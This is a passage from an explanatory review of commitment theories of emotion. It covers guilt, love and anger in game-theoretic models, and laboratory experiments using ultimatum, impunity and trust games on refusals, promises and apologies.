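Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, challenge the game theory behind Frank's account. They argue that he relies on constrained maximisation, which the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though she would gain by defecting. Ross and Dumouchel accept the economist Ken Binmore's criticism that this makes no mathematical sense. The payoffs in a game are supposed to reflect everything the players care about, and in a prisoner's dilemma defecting always gives the higher payoff. If a player would rather cooperate, the payoffs are wrong. Binmore (2006) likewise criticises Frank's readable dispositions as a revival of Gauthier's idea.

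In his book, Frank says that emotions and tastes are interchangeable for the purposes of analysis, so one can describe someone who wants to avoid guilt as having a taste for honesty. Suppose that cheating a cooperative partner would make a person feel guilty enough to cancel out 3 units of money. Cheating is then worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her, and cooperating is worth 4. She still prefers to defect against a defector, since 2 is better than 0. Two people with this taste are in an assurance game, in which each wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The monetary payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, but their preferences do not, so both can cooperate without acting against their preferences.

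This brings Frank close to Ross and Dumouchel, who accept his claim that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player's guilt gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate. Even if he is certain that she will cooperate, he earns 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. In the trust game, by contrast, a selfish first player does better to send money to a trustee who would feel guilty about keeping it. Guilt can support mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if the partner has similar feelings or players are free to avoid partners without them.

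Frank disagrees more deeply with Ross and Dumouchel about what an emotion is. Frank thinks of it as an internal state that others infer from outward signs. Ross and Dumouchel think of emotions as social signals that get their meaning from culturally evolved conventions and help people settle which game they are playing. Their view could explain how two people who both want to cooperate find out that they can. It explains the lost envelope less easily, because the finder can keep the money without anyone knowing there was a game.

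Frank replied in the same journal issue with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, and Ross and Dumouchel answered him in *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). As the titles suggest, the dispute had moved from the mathematics to whether there is any sincerity behind consistent behaviour for an observer to detect.

### Guilt as the cost of letting someone down

In the examples so far, guilt is a fixed cost of cheating. In *Guilt in Games* (2007), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg make it depend on what the other person expected. Someone who is averse to guilt chooses the action with the highest value of:

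own payoff − θ × (what the other player expected − what he gets)

The term in brackets is never negative and includes only disappointment the player could have prevented. The parameter θ measures sensitivity to guilt. The formula is a counterpart to the later model of frustration, but here the person who caused the disappointment feels the emotion.

Suppose the trustee in the trust game promises to return 4 of her 6 euros, and the first player believes with probability q that she will do it, so that he expects 4q on average. If she keeps her promise, she has 2 euros and no guilt. If she keeps all the money, she has 6 euros and guilt worth 4qθ. She therefore keeps her promise when:

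2 > 6 − 4qθ, which means θ > 1/q

Any θ above 1 is enough if he is certain that she will pay, but θ must be above 2 if he thinks the chance is only one half. She cannot observe q, so her choice depends on her own belief about it. A promise can bind her by raising his expectations, provided she thinks he believed it, and experiments on promises have tested this idea.

The second player can also learn from the first player's decision to send the money. If he cares only about money, he gives up a safe 3 euros only if 4q is at least 3, so she can infer that q is at least 3/4. She then pays if θ is above 4/3, even if she said nothing. If θ is between 1 and 4/3, she pays only if she believes that q is above 3/4.

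Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a second kind of guilt, in which people care about how much others blame them. It deters cheating less when cheating is hard to prove. If the first player would blame bad luck for a missing payment, a trustee who minds only being blamed can keep the money with little guilt, but one who minds letting the first player down would still feel guilty.

Guilt can start to spread more easily than a taste for refusing low offers. Suppose that first players recognise a trustee's type with probability p, and that guilt-prone trustees always return 4 euros. While these trustees are rare, first players send money only to those they recognise. The guilt-prone then average 2p euros and the guiltless earn nothing, so guilt has an advantage whenever p is above zero. In the ultimatum game, a committed responder needed p > 1/4, because she gave up 1 euro whenever a proposer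 failed to recognise her. An unrecognised guilt-prone trustee gives up nothing, because nobody would have sent her money even if she were guiltless.

Once more than three quarters of trustees are guilt-prone, first players also trust people whose type they don't recognise. Guilt-prone trustees then earn 2 euros. Guiltless ones keep 6 euros when they go unrecognised, so they average 6(1 − p), where p is the chance that they are recognised. Guilt-prone trustees therefore earn more only if p > 2/3. If p is lower, the share of guiltless trustees grows until the guilt-prone share falls back to three quarters. Frank's model gives the same share because people in both cases compare a safe 3 with a gamble on receiving 4.

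### Guilt and apology

Guilt can also be useful after a wrong. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, in *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016), distinguishes between guilt that deters people from behaving badly and guilt that leads them to make amends. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), Sarita Rosenstock and O'Connor modelled the second kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes defect by mistake and can then apologise. The guilt-prone players competed with cooperators, defectors, players who never forgive a defection, and players who apologise and keep defecting.

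A costly apology can separate sincere players from fakers. Suppose that n rounds remain after a mistake, with the payoffs from Frank's model. Without an apology, both players defect and earn 2 a round. If an apology restores cooperation, a sincere player earns 4 a round, a total gain of 2n. A faker who apologises and defects again earns 6 for one round, a gain of 4, before his partner stops cooperating. An apology that costs more than 4 but less than 2n is therefore worth making only for the sincere player. Such a cost exists only if more than two rounds remain.

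Rosenstock and O'Connor found that guilty apology was most likely to evolve when players interacted for a long time, apologizing reduced their payoff by a small or moderate amount, and guilt was hard to fake. If others can see that guilt is real, a smaller sacrifice is enough to make the apology convincing. Because the benefit comes from later rounds, these models support Trivers's account of guilt as a regulator of exchange more directly than the claim that guilt binds people in a last encounter.

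Guilt is also risky for someone whose partners feel none. Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulated this in 2017 with agents that counted their own defections in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the count reached a threshold, a guilt-prone agent gave up some of its payoff to relieve its guilt and changed its behaviour. Agents that did this regardless of their partner lost out to agents without guilt, and cooperation did not emerge. Cooperation could flourish when guilt-prone agents relieved their guilt only if a defecting partner did the same.

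An agent that responds to others must know something about them, and getting that information may lower its payoff. Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and The Anh Han later compared "social" guilt, which carries this extra loss, with "non-social" guilt, which depends only on the agent's own conduct. In populations where anyone could meet anyone, guilt survived only within a fairly narrow range of payoff losses. The range was wider on networks, where agents met the same neighbours and guilt-prone agents could form clusters. Even non-social guilt could survive there, because the clusters protected these agents from exploiters. Guilt therefore doesn't always have to respond to other people's feelings, but an agent that feels it unconditionally needs guilt-prone neighbours. Researchers have since built similar forms of guilt into learning agents.

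### Love and the search for a partner

Frank's account of love begins with the time and effort it takes to search for a partner. Nobody can meet everyone, so at some point it makes sense to settle for a good match even though better ones exist. Suppose a woman meets one potential partner a year, each one's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and each further year of searching leaves her worse off by 0.8 on the same scale. If the best person she has found is worth v, another year of searching improves on him by (10 − v)²/20 on average. This equals 0.8 when v = 6, so she should settle down with the first person worth at least 6.

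The same calculation gives her reasons to leave. Suppose she settles with someone worth 7 and still meets one possible partner a year through work or friends, without any effort. Each year, the new person has a 30% chance of being better. If she chose her partner only for his looks, income and wit, someone with more of each is a better choice for the same reasons. If illness reduces his value to 3, she should start searching again even before she meets anyone better.

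If he reasons the same way about her, the couple has a 49% chance of getting through a given year and can expect to last about two years. Suppose they could buy a house that costs each of them €60,000 and is worth €20,000 a year to each while they stay together. They would need three years to get their money back, so neither should buy.

Love can make the investment safe without being unconditional. Suppose each partner is attached enough to leave only for someone worth more than 9, so that each values the other, a 7, at 2 points more than an equally good stranger. The yearly chance of leaving falls to 10% for each, the couple can expect to last more than five years, and the house becomes worth buying. If only one of them feels this way, they can expect to last 2.7 years, which is still too short to justify buying it.

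A person in love may lose out at the time by turning down someone worth 8 who comes along. The philosopher John Michael discusses a related problem in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022). A decision is useful only if people don't reopen it at every turn, but sticking to it blindly would be foolish, and Michael Bratman's influential theory of intentions gives no rule for when to reconsider. In the example, love supplies a rough rule by raising the standard an alternative must meet.

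Bad times are the hardest test of commitment to a partner. An essay in Prospect on Frank's theory describes a female animal that deserts a wounded mate, as she would if she coldly calculated her interests. Emotions stop people from doing this, and the essay argues that people benefit in the long run because their marriages survive. Akdeniz and van Veelen interpret the preoccupation with sincerity as evidence that people can commit to caring for each other for better or worse. They also note that people care about whether someone would have helped them, even if the occasion never arose. How partners behave while both are healthy reveals little about whether they would help each other in bad times, so the feeling behind the behavior matters.

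But an attachment that survives illness may also survive mistreatment. If someone knows his partner will stay whatever he does, he has less to lose by treating her badly.

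## Experiments on anger and refusal in people

Anger can get people better offers only if it makes them turn down money and if proposers can tell that it will. Experimenters have tested both conditions, mostly with the ultimatum game.

### What people refuse

In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. The refusal rate is low because most offers are fairly generous. When proposers offer about a fifth of the sum, responders refuse about half the time.

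Because responders often refuse low offers, even a selfish proposer who knows this has reason to be fair. If he offers 2 euros out of 10 and half of responders refuse, he earns 4 on average. If he offers 5, hardly anyone refuses, so he earns almost 5.

People refuse offers less often when refusing costs them more money. In *Money talks*, an experiment with 28 participants, people refused 56% of unfair offers at low stakes and 38% at high stakes. They also refused 34% of all offers from people, fair and unfair, but 18% of those from computers. Sally Blount had reported a similar difference in 1995, using a random device instead of a computer. Because a computer has no intentions, the gap suggests that people react partly to how somebody has treated them and not only to how little they get.

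The gap does not always appear, however. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* reports that people refused more human offers than computer offers, but whether the difference was larger for unfair offers depended on the statistical method. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where each offer also included a share for a passive third player, responders accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers. Some refusals must therefore come from dislike of the division itself.

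### Whether anger causes refusals

*Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1996) proposed that responders see a small offer as unfair, feel wounded pride and anger, and refuse out of spite. In its experiment, responders' reported anger predicted refusals better than their judgements of fairness did. *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin, 2009) criticised the experiment for inferring anger from open-ended answers, and for collecting those answers before responders decided, which may have influenced their decisions.

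In a pilot study, Srivastava and colleagues gave 141 students an offer of either $2 or $4 out of $10, supposedly from another student. Of those offered $2, 57% refused, compared with 19% of those offered $4. The students offered $2 also rated their anger higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.8. Once the analysis took anger into account, the size of the offer no longer predicted refusal. But the students rated their anger after deciding, so some may have concluded that they were angry because they had refused.

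The main experiments changed what responders thought had caused their anger. Responders who could blame their anger on an unrelated event refused fewer unfair offers, although they considered the offers just as unfair. An outside explanation for sadness did not reduce refusals. This is good evidence that anger causes some refusals, since the offers and the judgements of fairness stayed the same. Anger probably does not cause all of them, because Srivastava and colleagues found that perceived unfairness had a separate effect.

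In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, Fabiansson and Denson (2012) made people angry before they bargained. Fifty students gave a short speech about their life goals over a video link. Some then read that their speech was boring and a waste of time, while others received neutral comments. The insulted students later refused more offers from the person who had insulted them. In a second experiment, students who tried to see the insult objectively stayed calmer during the bargaining than students who distracted themselves, but the two groups accepted about the same number of offers.

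Studies of temperament also give a mixed picture. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, paired unfair offers with rude messages and found that people who were generally prone to anger refused more of the offers, but irritable people did not. In *I'm Worth More than That*, people who refused most unfair offers tended to have more positive and fewer negative emotions in everyday life. Someone may refuse a bad offer out of self-respect without being quick to anger.

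The frustration model, in which anger grows with the gap between what someone expected and what they can still get, has partial experimental support. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, tested it in a game where the proposer chose between a fair division and a greedy offer. Responders who had expected the fair division were more likely to refuse the greedy offer, as the model predicts. Responders who decided after seeing the offer also refused more often than those who had to decide in advance, before anything had disappointed them. But increasing the responder's share of the fair division, which should have made the greedy offer more frustrating, had no significant effect.

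Other evidence is less favourable. Oosterbeek and colleagues found in their pooled data that responders who decide in advance are less willing to accept. Aina and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Persson in which unexpectedly low payoffs upset people but did not make them punish anyone.

Even when anger leads to refusals, it may not last long. Aina and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted more low offers after a delay, and one in which time pressure made them refuse more. Fabiansson and Denson describe another in which people had to wait two and a half minutes before responding to an unfair offer. Those who spent the time writing about their feelings punished the proposer more than those who wrote about their thoughts or about a trip to the grocery store.

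One sign of emotional commitment is that it persists when a person recalculates her interests, and in these experiments that persistence looks weak. A short burst of anger is enough in the ultimatum game, where a refusal is immediate and final. But a proposer who could make the responder wait a few minutes would have less to fear from her anger.

### Refusals that cost only the responder

In the ordinary ultimatum game, refusing takes money from the proposer. A responder could refuse calmly because she wants to punish him or prefers both players to have nothing. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) removed these motives with two variants of the game. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does, so a refusal costs only her. The private impunity game has the same payoffs, but the proposer never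 learns what she chose.

Suppose the proposer keeps 800 yen and offers the responder 200. If she accepts, he has 600 yen more than she does. If she refuses, he still keeps his 800 yen and she gets nothing, which leaves her poorer and widens the gap to 800 yen. In the private version, she cannot even show him that she is angry.

Yamagishi and colleagues compared the games in three experiments. In the first, participants said in advance how they would respond to various offers. In the second, they responded to a single offer, and in the third to a series of separate offers. Between 60% and 70% refused unfair offers in the standard ultimatum game, compared with 30–40% in the impunity game and a similar share in its private version.

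The researchers interpreted this as evidence for emotional commitment. On their account, anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. They then behave consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, earns them a reputation for reliable commitment. Refusing in private gains them nothing, but the disposition behind it benefits them in other situations.

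Participants may instead have been thinking of the experimenters, who could have found out what they chose. An experimenter collected each sealed envelope and later returned it, possibly with money inside. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) therefore ran a more private version with 427 students, reported in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*. Each student took an envelope from a box of about 200 and carried it into a cubicle. The envelope contained an offer, usually 2 yuan out of 10, and the money itself. The student either took the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box.

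When nobody could know their choice, 31% of students refused the 2 yuan offer. The share was 53% when students were alone but believed the proposer would learn their choice, and 58–59% when an experimenter watched them. Concern for reputation therefore seems to account for nearly half of the refusals made in front of an experimenter, but not for the rest.

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to negative emotion, but their other results raise doubts. They asked the students how they would respond to a range of offers. Under full privacy, 36% said they would refuse 2 yuan, but 24% said they would refuse 8, which would leave the proposer with only 2. An offer that generous gives nobody a reason to be angry. If whatever motivated those refusals was equally common among people offered 2 yuan, anger would explain only about a third of the private refusals. The sums were also tiny,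 since 2 yuan was worth about 30 US cents, and some students may have guessed that the proposers were fictitious.

The main evidence against Yamagishi and colleagues comes from *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023). Real proposers and responders played 48 games with randomly changing partners. In each game, the proposer offered either an equal split or 20% of the sum. Only the responder knew whether the game was an ultimatum game or an impunity game, so proposers could not treat the two games differently. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but only 6.5% in the impunity game.

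Responders also reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they almost never refused. In each session, four responders wore electrodes that measured facial muscle and brain activity. Unfair offers made them frown. A brain signal that the researchers associate with violated expectations predicted refusal, but frowning did not. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse in order to punish unfairness or restore equality, not because anger overrides their judgement.

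Earlier results had varied just as widely. *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk, 2011) describes an experiment in which people who could not punish the proposer accepted nearly every unfair offer. Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that one earlier experiment found few refusals because it did not present the choice as one between accepting and rejecting. Buskens and colleagues did present it that way and still found few. A better explanation for their low rate may be that they asked participants for dozens of decisions, since an insulting offer probably matters less after many repetitions. Participants' average reported anger was at most between "a little" and "moderate".

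The commitment theory does not require people to refuse offers when refusing harms nobody else. A responder's threat to refuse works because the proposer would lose his share. If he keeps it anyway, as in the impunity game, her refusal deters nothing, and a disposition to refuse only when it hurts him would be just as effective and cost her less. In the frustration model, an angry responder gives up money only to reduce the other player's payoff, so she would accept every offer in the impunity game.

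Buskens and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of unprofitable retaliation. Proposers did not learn about individual refusals and saw only their total earnings after the last game, so a refusal could not teach a proposer a lesson or give the responder a reputation for toughness. Responders still gave up their money in a third of the unfair ultimatum games. The results count against the idea that blind rage drives these refusals, but they don't show whether the disposition behind them is closer to an emotion or to a principle.

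### Showing anger and faking it

A disposition to refuse is useful only if proposers also notice it. In 2014, Lawrence Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more credible. Reed and DeScioli explain that proposers divided one dollar online after seeing a short video of the responder and her written demand for either 50% or 70% of the money. The woman in the video was actually an actress, who looked either angry or neutral.

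The actress's angry face increased offers only when she demanded 70%. Proposers probably already believed that someone would refuse an offer of less than half, so anger added little to that threat. If the face had simply frightened them or made them feel guilty, it should have increased offers in both cases. The experiment is good evidence that people treat anger as a sign that someone means what they say, but it does not show that they are right, because the actress never had to refuse an offer.

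In a 2017 experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, people who refused low offers had angrier facial expressions, according to Aina and colleagues. Observers could also identify them better than chance from photographs taken before the responders had heard about the game. This supports the idea that others can observe a person's commitment to refusing low offers, but doing better than chance may not be enough for that commitment to spread. In the worked example with 10 euros, the committed type could spread only if proposers recognised a committed responder more than a quarter of the time.

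Displayed anger can also win concessions without an extreme demand. In experiments by van Dijk and colleagues in 2008, proposers offered more to angry responders than to happy ones. *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal* explains that proposers took anger as a sign that the responder would refuse a low offer. Van Dijk and colleagues also found that anger backfired when a refusal would cost the proposer little, as one would expect if anger works as a threat of refusal.

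Anger backfired more generally in an experiment by Ferracci, Giuliani and colleagues (2021), in *Shall I Show My Emotions?*. Participants saw photographs of responders before making them offers, and offered the most to happy faces, less to neutral ones and the least to angry and disgusted ones. Majidi and Borhani (2025), in *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation*, also found lower offers to faces they had digitally altered to look more threatening, though these faces did not show anger.

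One difference is that the actress in the 2014 experiment made a specific demand, while the people in the photographs demanded nothing. A proposer who sees only a scowl doesn't know what would satisfy the other person, and may simply dislike him. Both papers cite an experiment by Lelieveld and colleagues that supports this explanation. In it, anger at an offer won concessions, but anger at the person who made it did not.

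Opponents can also exploit a visible temper. In a 2014 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas, cited by Aina and colleagues, people deliberately angered their opponents in games where this could give them an advantage.

The theory also predicts that anger, like honesty, is hard to fake. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben van Kleef tested this in 2013 by comparing two ways of acting angry. In surface acting, negotiators put on an angry expression without feeling angry. In deep acting, they made themselves feel some of the anger they showed. Surface acting made the other side trust them less and demand more, while deep acting made them seem tougher and reduced the other side's demands.

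Poorly faked anger can therefore be worse than none, which helps explain why calm people don't all pretend to be angry. But the actress in the 2014 experiment convinced proposers with a trained expression, so convincing fakes are possible with practice. Deep acting blurs the distinction between real and faked anger. Someone who makes herself angry before a negotiation has chosen to bind herself, much like Schelling's buyer when he places his bet.

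Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found in 2005 that people refused fewer greedy offers when they could express their anger by sending the proposer a message. For some people, then, refusing is partly a way of telling the proposer what they think of him. This is a difficulty for the commitment theory, because a proposer has little to fear from a responder who will send a message instead of refusing.

### Anger as bargaining and revenge as deterrence

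Xiao and Houser's result fits more easily with the main rival, the recalibration theory. Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed in 2009 that anger evolved to make other people give more weight to the angry person's interests. Suppose a neighbour blocks your drive for an hour to save himself five minutes. He has acted as if an hour of your time were worth less than five minutes of his. If you think you deserve more consideration than that, you get angry and threaten to harm him or to stop doing things for him. You can stop being angry once he shows that he will treat you better.

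The theory predicts that people who can do more harm or provide more benefits will get angry more easily, because they have more to bargain with. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* (Hagen and Rosenström, 2016) summarises the evidence. Among male college students in the United States, those with greater upper-body strength were more prone to anger, felt entitled to more and said they won more of their conflicts. Among women, physical attractiveness rather than strength predicted these outcomes. Among Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa, companions rated stronger people of both sexes as angrier.

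These correlations support the recalibration theory, but they have other possible explanations. Strong men may have learned that getting angry works for them, and people who feel entitled may overestimate how often they win. The commitment theory does not obviously predict the correlation with strength, because a strong man can often carry out a threat with little harm to himself and so has less need of an emotion to make it credible. Strength makes no difference in the ultimatum game, because any responder can destroy the whole sum by refusing.

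Both theories can explain why anger leads to better offers, and why people refuse fewer offers from computers, which can neither respect them nor fear them. The theories differ more over refusals that nobody will hear about. A student who leaves 2 yuan in an anonymous envelope cannot change how anyone treats her, and neither can a responder whose refusal is hidden in a proposer's total earnings. These cases favour the idea of a disposition that still operates when bargaining is pointless. Defenders of the recalibration theory can reply that such secrecy was rare when anger evolved.

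Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argued in 2013 that revenge evolved to deter further harm, both by the culprit and by others who see or hear about the revenge. They proposed that forgiveness evolved alongside it to preserve valuable relationships, so people should be slower to take revenge on someone whose future help they need. People should also be quicker to take revenge in front of an audience, which fits the higher refusal rate when an experimenter was watching.

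In this theory, revenge can be worth its cost. If punishing a thief costs the victim 3 euros and prevents two later thefts of 2 euros each, the victim gains 1 euro overall, so a patient person with no temper would also punish the thief. If the punishment would prevent only one later theft, the victim would lose 1 euro, so emotional commitment is needed to carry it out.

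## Experiments on promises, guilt and apology in people

In a one-off trust game, a selfish trustee would return nothing, whatever she had promised, so a sensible first player would ignore her promises. Economists have used such games to test whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce, and whether they do so out of guilt.

### A promise to a stranger

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students play a trust game once with an anonymous partner. If the first player opted out, each got $5. If he opted in, the second player, the trustee, could keep $14 and leave him with nothing. Alternatively, she could take $10 and roll a die, which paid him $12 unless it came up 1, an average of $10. If he got nothing, he couldn't tell whether she had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

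Some trustees could send the first player a written message before he decided. Without messages, 44% of trustees chose to roll and 56% of first players opted in. With messages, these shares rose to 67% and 74%. When opting out paid each player $7, messages also raised the share of trustees who chose to roll, from 25% to 49%. Messages from the first player made no significant difference.

Most of the effect seems to have come from promises. Across both versions, 79% of trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. A first player who trusted a promise could therefore expect about $7.90, which was more than he could get by opting out. Without a promise, he could expect only $3.30. Trustees who kept their word also earned more, getting $10 instead of the $5 or $7 they would have had if the first player had opted out.

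*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under double-blind procedures gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so fear of the experimenters' disapproval does not explain the result. The effect of promises also lasts longer than anger, which can fade within minutes. In another set of trust games, communication raised cooperation by about half, and its effect was just as strong when trustees made their decision three weeks later.

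The form of the promise matters, however. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), trustees could send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had without messages. A promise may bind people more when they word it themselves, or first players may not take a ready-made one seriously.

Trustworthy people may also be more likely to make promises. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports that trustees who wrote a promise were more trustworthy even when the promise was not delivered. But when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises, average trustworthiness did not fall. In that experiment, promises seem to have revealed who was trustworthy without making anyone more so. If so, promises could still help first players decide whom to trust, but would not commit anyone.

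### Other people's expectations or one's own word

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt aversion, arguing that a promise raises the first player's expectations, so the trustee would feel guiltier about disappointing him. After the decisions, they asked trustees to guess how likely first players had thought a roll would be. In every version of the game, trustees who rolled gave higher guesses than those who did not.

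The guesses differed too little to explain the whole gap in roll rates between 79% and 33%. A trustee who cheats gains $4, so under the guilt formula she rolls only if her sensitivity to guilt is above 0.4 divided by her guess of the probability the first player gave to a roll. Trustees who had promised guessed 63% on average and the others 55%, so the sensitivity needed falls only from 0.73 to 0.63. To explain the whole gap, nearly half of all trustees would need a sensitivity within that narrow range. But the guesses were about first players in general, so they may understate how much a trustee thought she had raised her own partner's hopes.

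Vanberg (2008), *Why Do People Keep Their Promises? An Experimental Test of Two Explanations*, separated guilt over disappointing others' expectations from attachment to one's own word. In the experiment, 192 students chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would decide whether to roll a die, and most promised to roll. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner and let them read what somebody else had promised that person. The partners didn't know about the switch, so it could not lower their expectations.

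Among deciders who had made a promise, 73% rolled for the person they had made it to, but only 54% rolled for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. That was hardly more than the 52% who rolled for a new partner who had received no promise. Deciders therefore cared about more than disappointing people, or they would have honoured a stranger's promise as readily as their own. Vanberg notes that guilt may still be the motive, because people can feel guilty about breaking their word itself.

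Researchers in Rome got the opposite result when they added partner switching to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only the trustee sends messages. Trustees who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the partner they had promised, 70% for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, and 59% for a new partner who had received no promise. This pattern fits guilt over disappointed expectations.

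The conversation may explain the difference. Vanberg's students could promise each other the same thing, which is closer to an agreement than to a one-sided promise. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Promises or Agreements?* that people were most inclined to keep a promise if the other person had made one in return.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed expectations while keeping each trustee matched with the person they had made a promise to. After the promise, both players learned whether the trustee had a 5/6 or a 1/6 chance of being able to pay. Trustees stated what they would pay in each case if they could. Those who had promised paid an average of $7.08 out of $12 when the chance was high and $6.48 when it was low. A partner who fully believed the promise could expect $10 when the chance was high and $2 when it was low, so a fivefold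 difference in expectations changed payments by less than a tenth. Among trustees who had made no promise, the difference in payments was not significant.

Expectations therefore seem to matter, but not much among strangers in a laboratory. Trustees may also be motivated by a dislike of unequal outcomes. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and fairness*, designed a trust game in which guilt aversion and dislike of inequality predict opposite effects when the first player has more at stake. Among 128 participants, higher stakes reduced trustees' cooperation from 44% to 20%, which supports dislike of inequality. This motive cannot explain why promises have an effect, because promises don't change the payoffs.

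Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, concluded that the evidence is consistent with guilt aversion but hardly distinguishes it from an internalised norm. The distinction matters most for the commitment theory when a trustee thinks nobody believed her promise. Guilt over disappointed expectations then barely restrains her, but an internalised norm of keeping her word still does.

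Psychological questionnaires provide better evidence that an emotion is involved. *Guilt Aversion in Economics and Psychology* (2019) reports that people whose choices in trust and dictator games imply a high sensitivity to guilt also score high on a standard test of guilt-proneness. In *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013), guilt-proneness predicted cooperation even after controlling for promises and beliefs. These are correlations, but they make it less likely that "guilt" is only a name for a term in an equation.

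### Predicting who will cooperate

Frank's model of honesty requires people to recognise cooperators before dealing with them. He tested this in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the other two. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. After the conversation, the 99 participants predicted what the others in their group would do.

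About 74% of choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection, which is more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%. But only 76% of all predictions were correct, and predicting cooperation every time would have been correct 74% of the time.

That ability is far too weak for Frank's model. Suppose people judged cooperative paired up with each other, as did those judged uncooperative. At these rates, cooperators would have a cooperative partner 77% of the time and defectors 66% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points. With the experiment's payoffs, which had the same proportions as the model's, cooperators earn more than defectors only if the gap is above 50 points.

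People do appear to be able to predict whether a partner will cooperate. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined the original experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own. Overall, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected. For example, if players predicted cooperation for 70% of defectors, they would predict it for about 84% of cooperators. The results varied a lot, and one of the six experiments found no sign of the ability.

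Frank expects long acquaintance to reveal character, but there is little evidence for or against this. In one of the replications, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In another, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, which was no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues note that people seem to predict less accurately when they see only a photograph or video, or when nobody has told them that a game will follow. People who know about the game can discuss it, so they may be judging how convincingly someone promises to cooperate rather than a general look of honesty.

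Sparks and colleagues also doubt that students who have just talked face to face treat the game as their last encounter, since they may meet again on campus. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) offer an evolutionary explanation of cooperation with strangers based on the same uncertainty. Our ancestors met many of the same people repeatedly, often over decades. Suppose that cooperating with a stranger means giving up 2 units of benefit but starts a relationship worth 20 if the two meet again. Cooperation is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of meeting again is above 10%, even if most such strangers never meet again.

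Experiments can show that guilt helps people keep promises today, but not that natural selection favoured guilt because it made promises credible. Trustees might behave the same way if guilt had evolved to protect lasting friendships, or if parents taught children to feel bad about breaking their word.

### Guilt and apology after a breach

Guilt can also change behaviour after someone has cheated. In the first of two experiments that Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au reported in 2003, players wrote about an occasion when they had felt guilty and then continued a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those who had been uncooperative began to cooperate more. The guilt they recalled had nothing to do with the game, which suggests that the feeling itself influenced them. In the second experiment, people who felt guilty after making a selfish offer in an ultimatum game made more generous offers a week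 later. Here the researchers measured guilt rather than inducing it, so those who felt it may have been more generous people anyway.

Anger and guilt had opposite effects in *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, in which participants played a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Anger at others' overuse led to retaliation and more defection, while guilt led people to restore cooperation. Selfish and prosocial participants reported similar anger, but the prosocial ones were less likely to act on it. In a different game that allowed punishment, players who felt guilty or ashamed held back from retaliating when someone punished them.

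An injured partner cannot see guilt directly, and an apology is as easy to fake as a promise. In *Predictable and predictive emotions*, trustees promised investors a return, and after the game both sides reported their emotions. The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game and let trustees send one message before it. The players' emotions helped to predict who apologised and who trusted again. In a 2013 report on games of the same design, Eric Schniter, Roman Sheremeta and Daniel Sznycer found that about 19% of trustees who had been trusted broke their promises. These trustees used apologies and more generous promises to win back trust, and the messages helped somewhat even though their senders had just broken their word.

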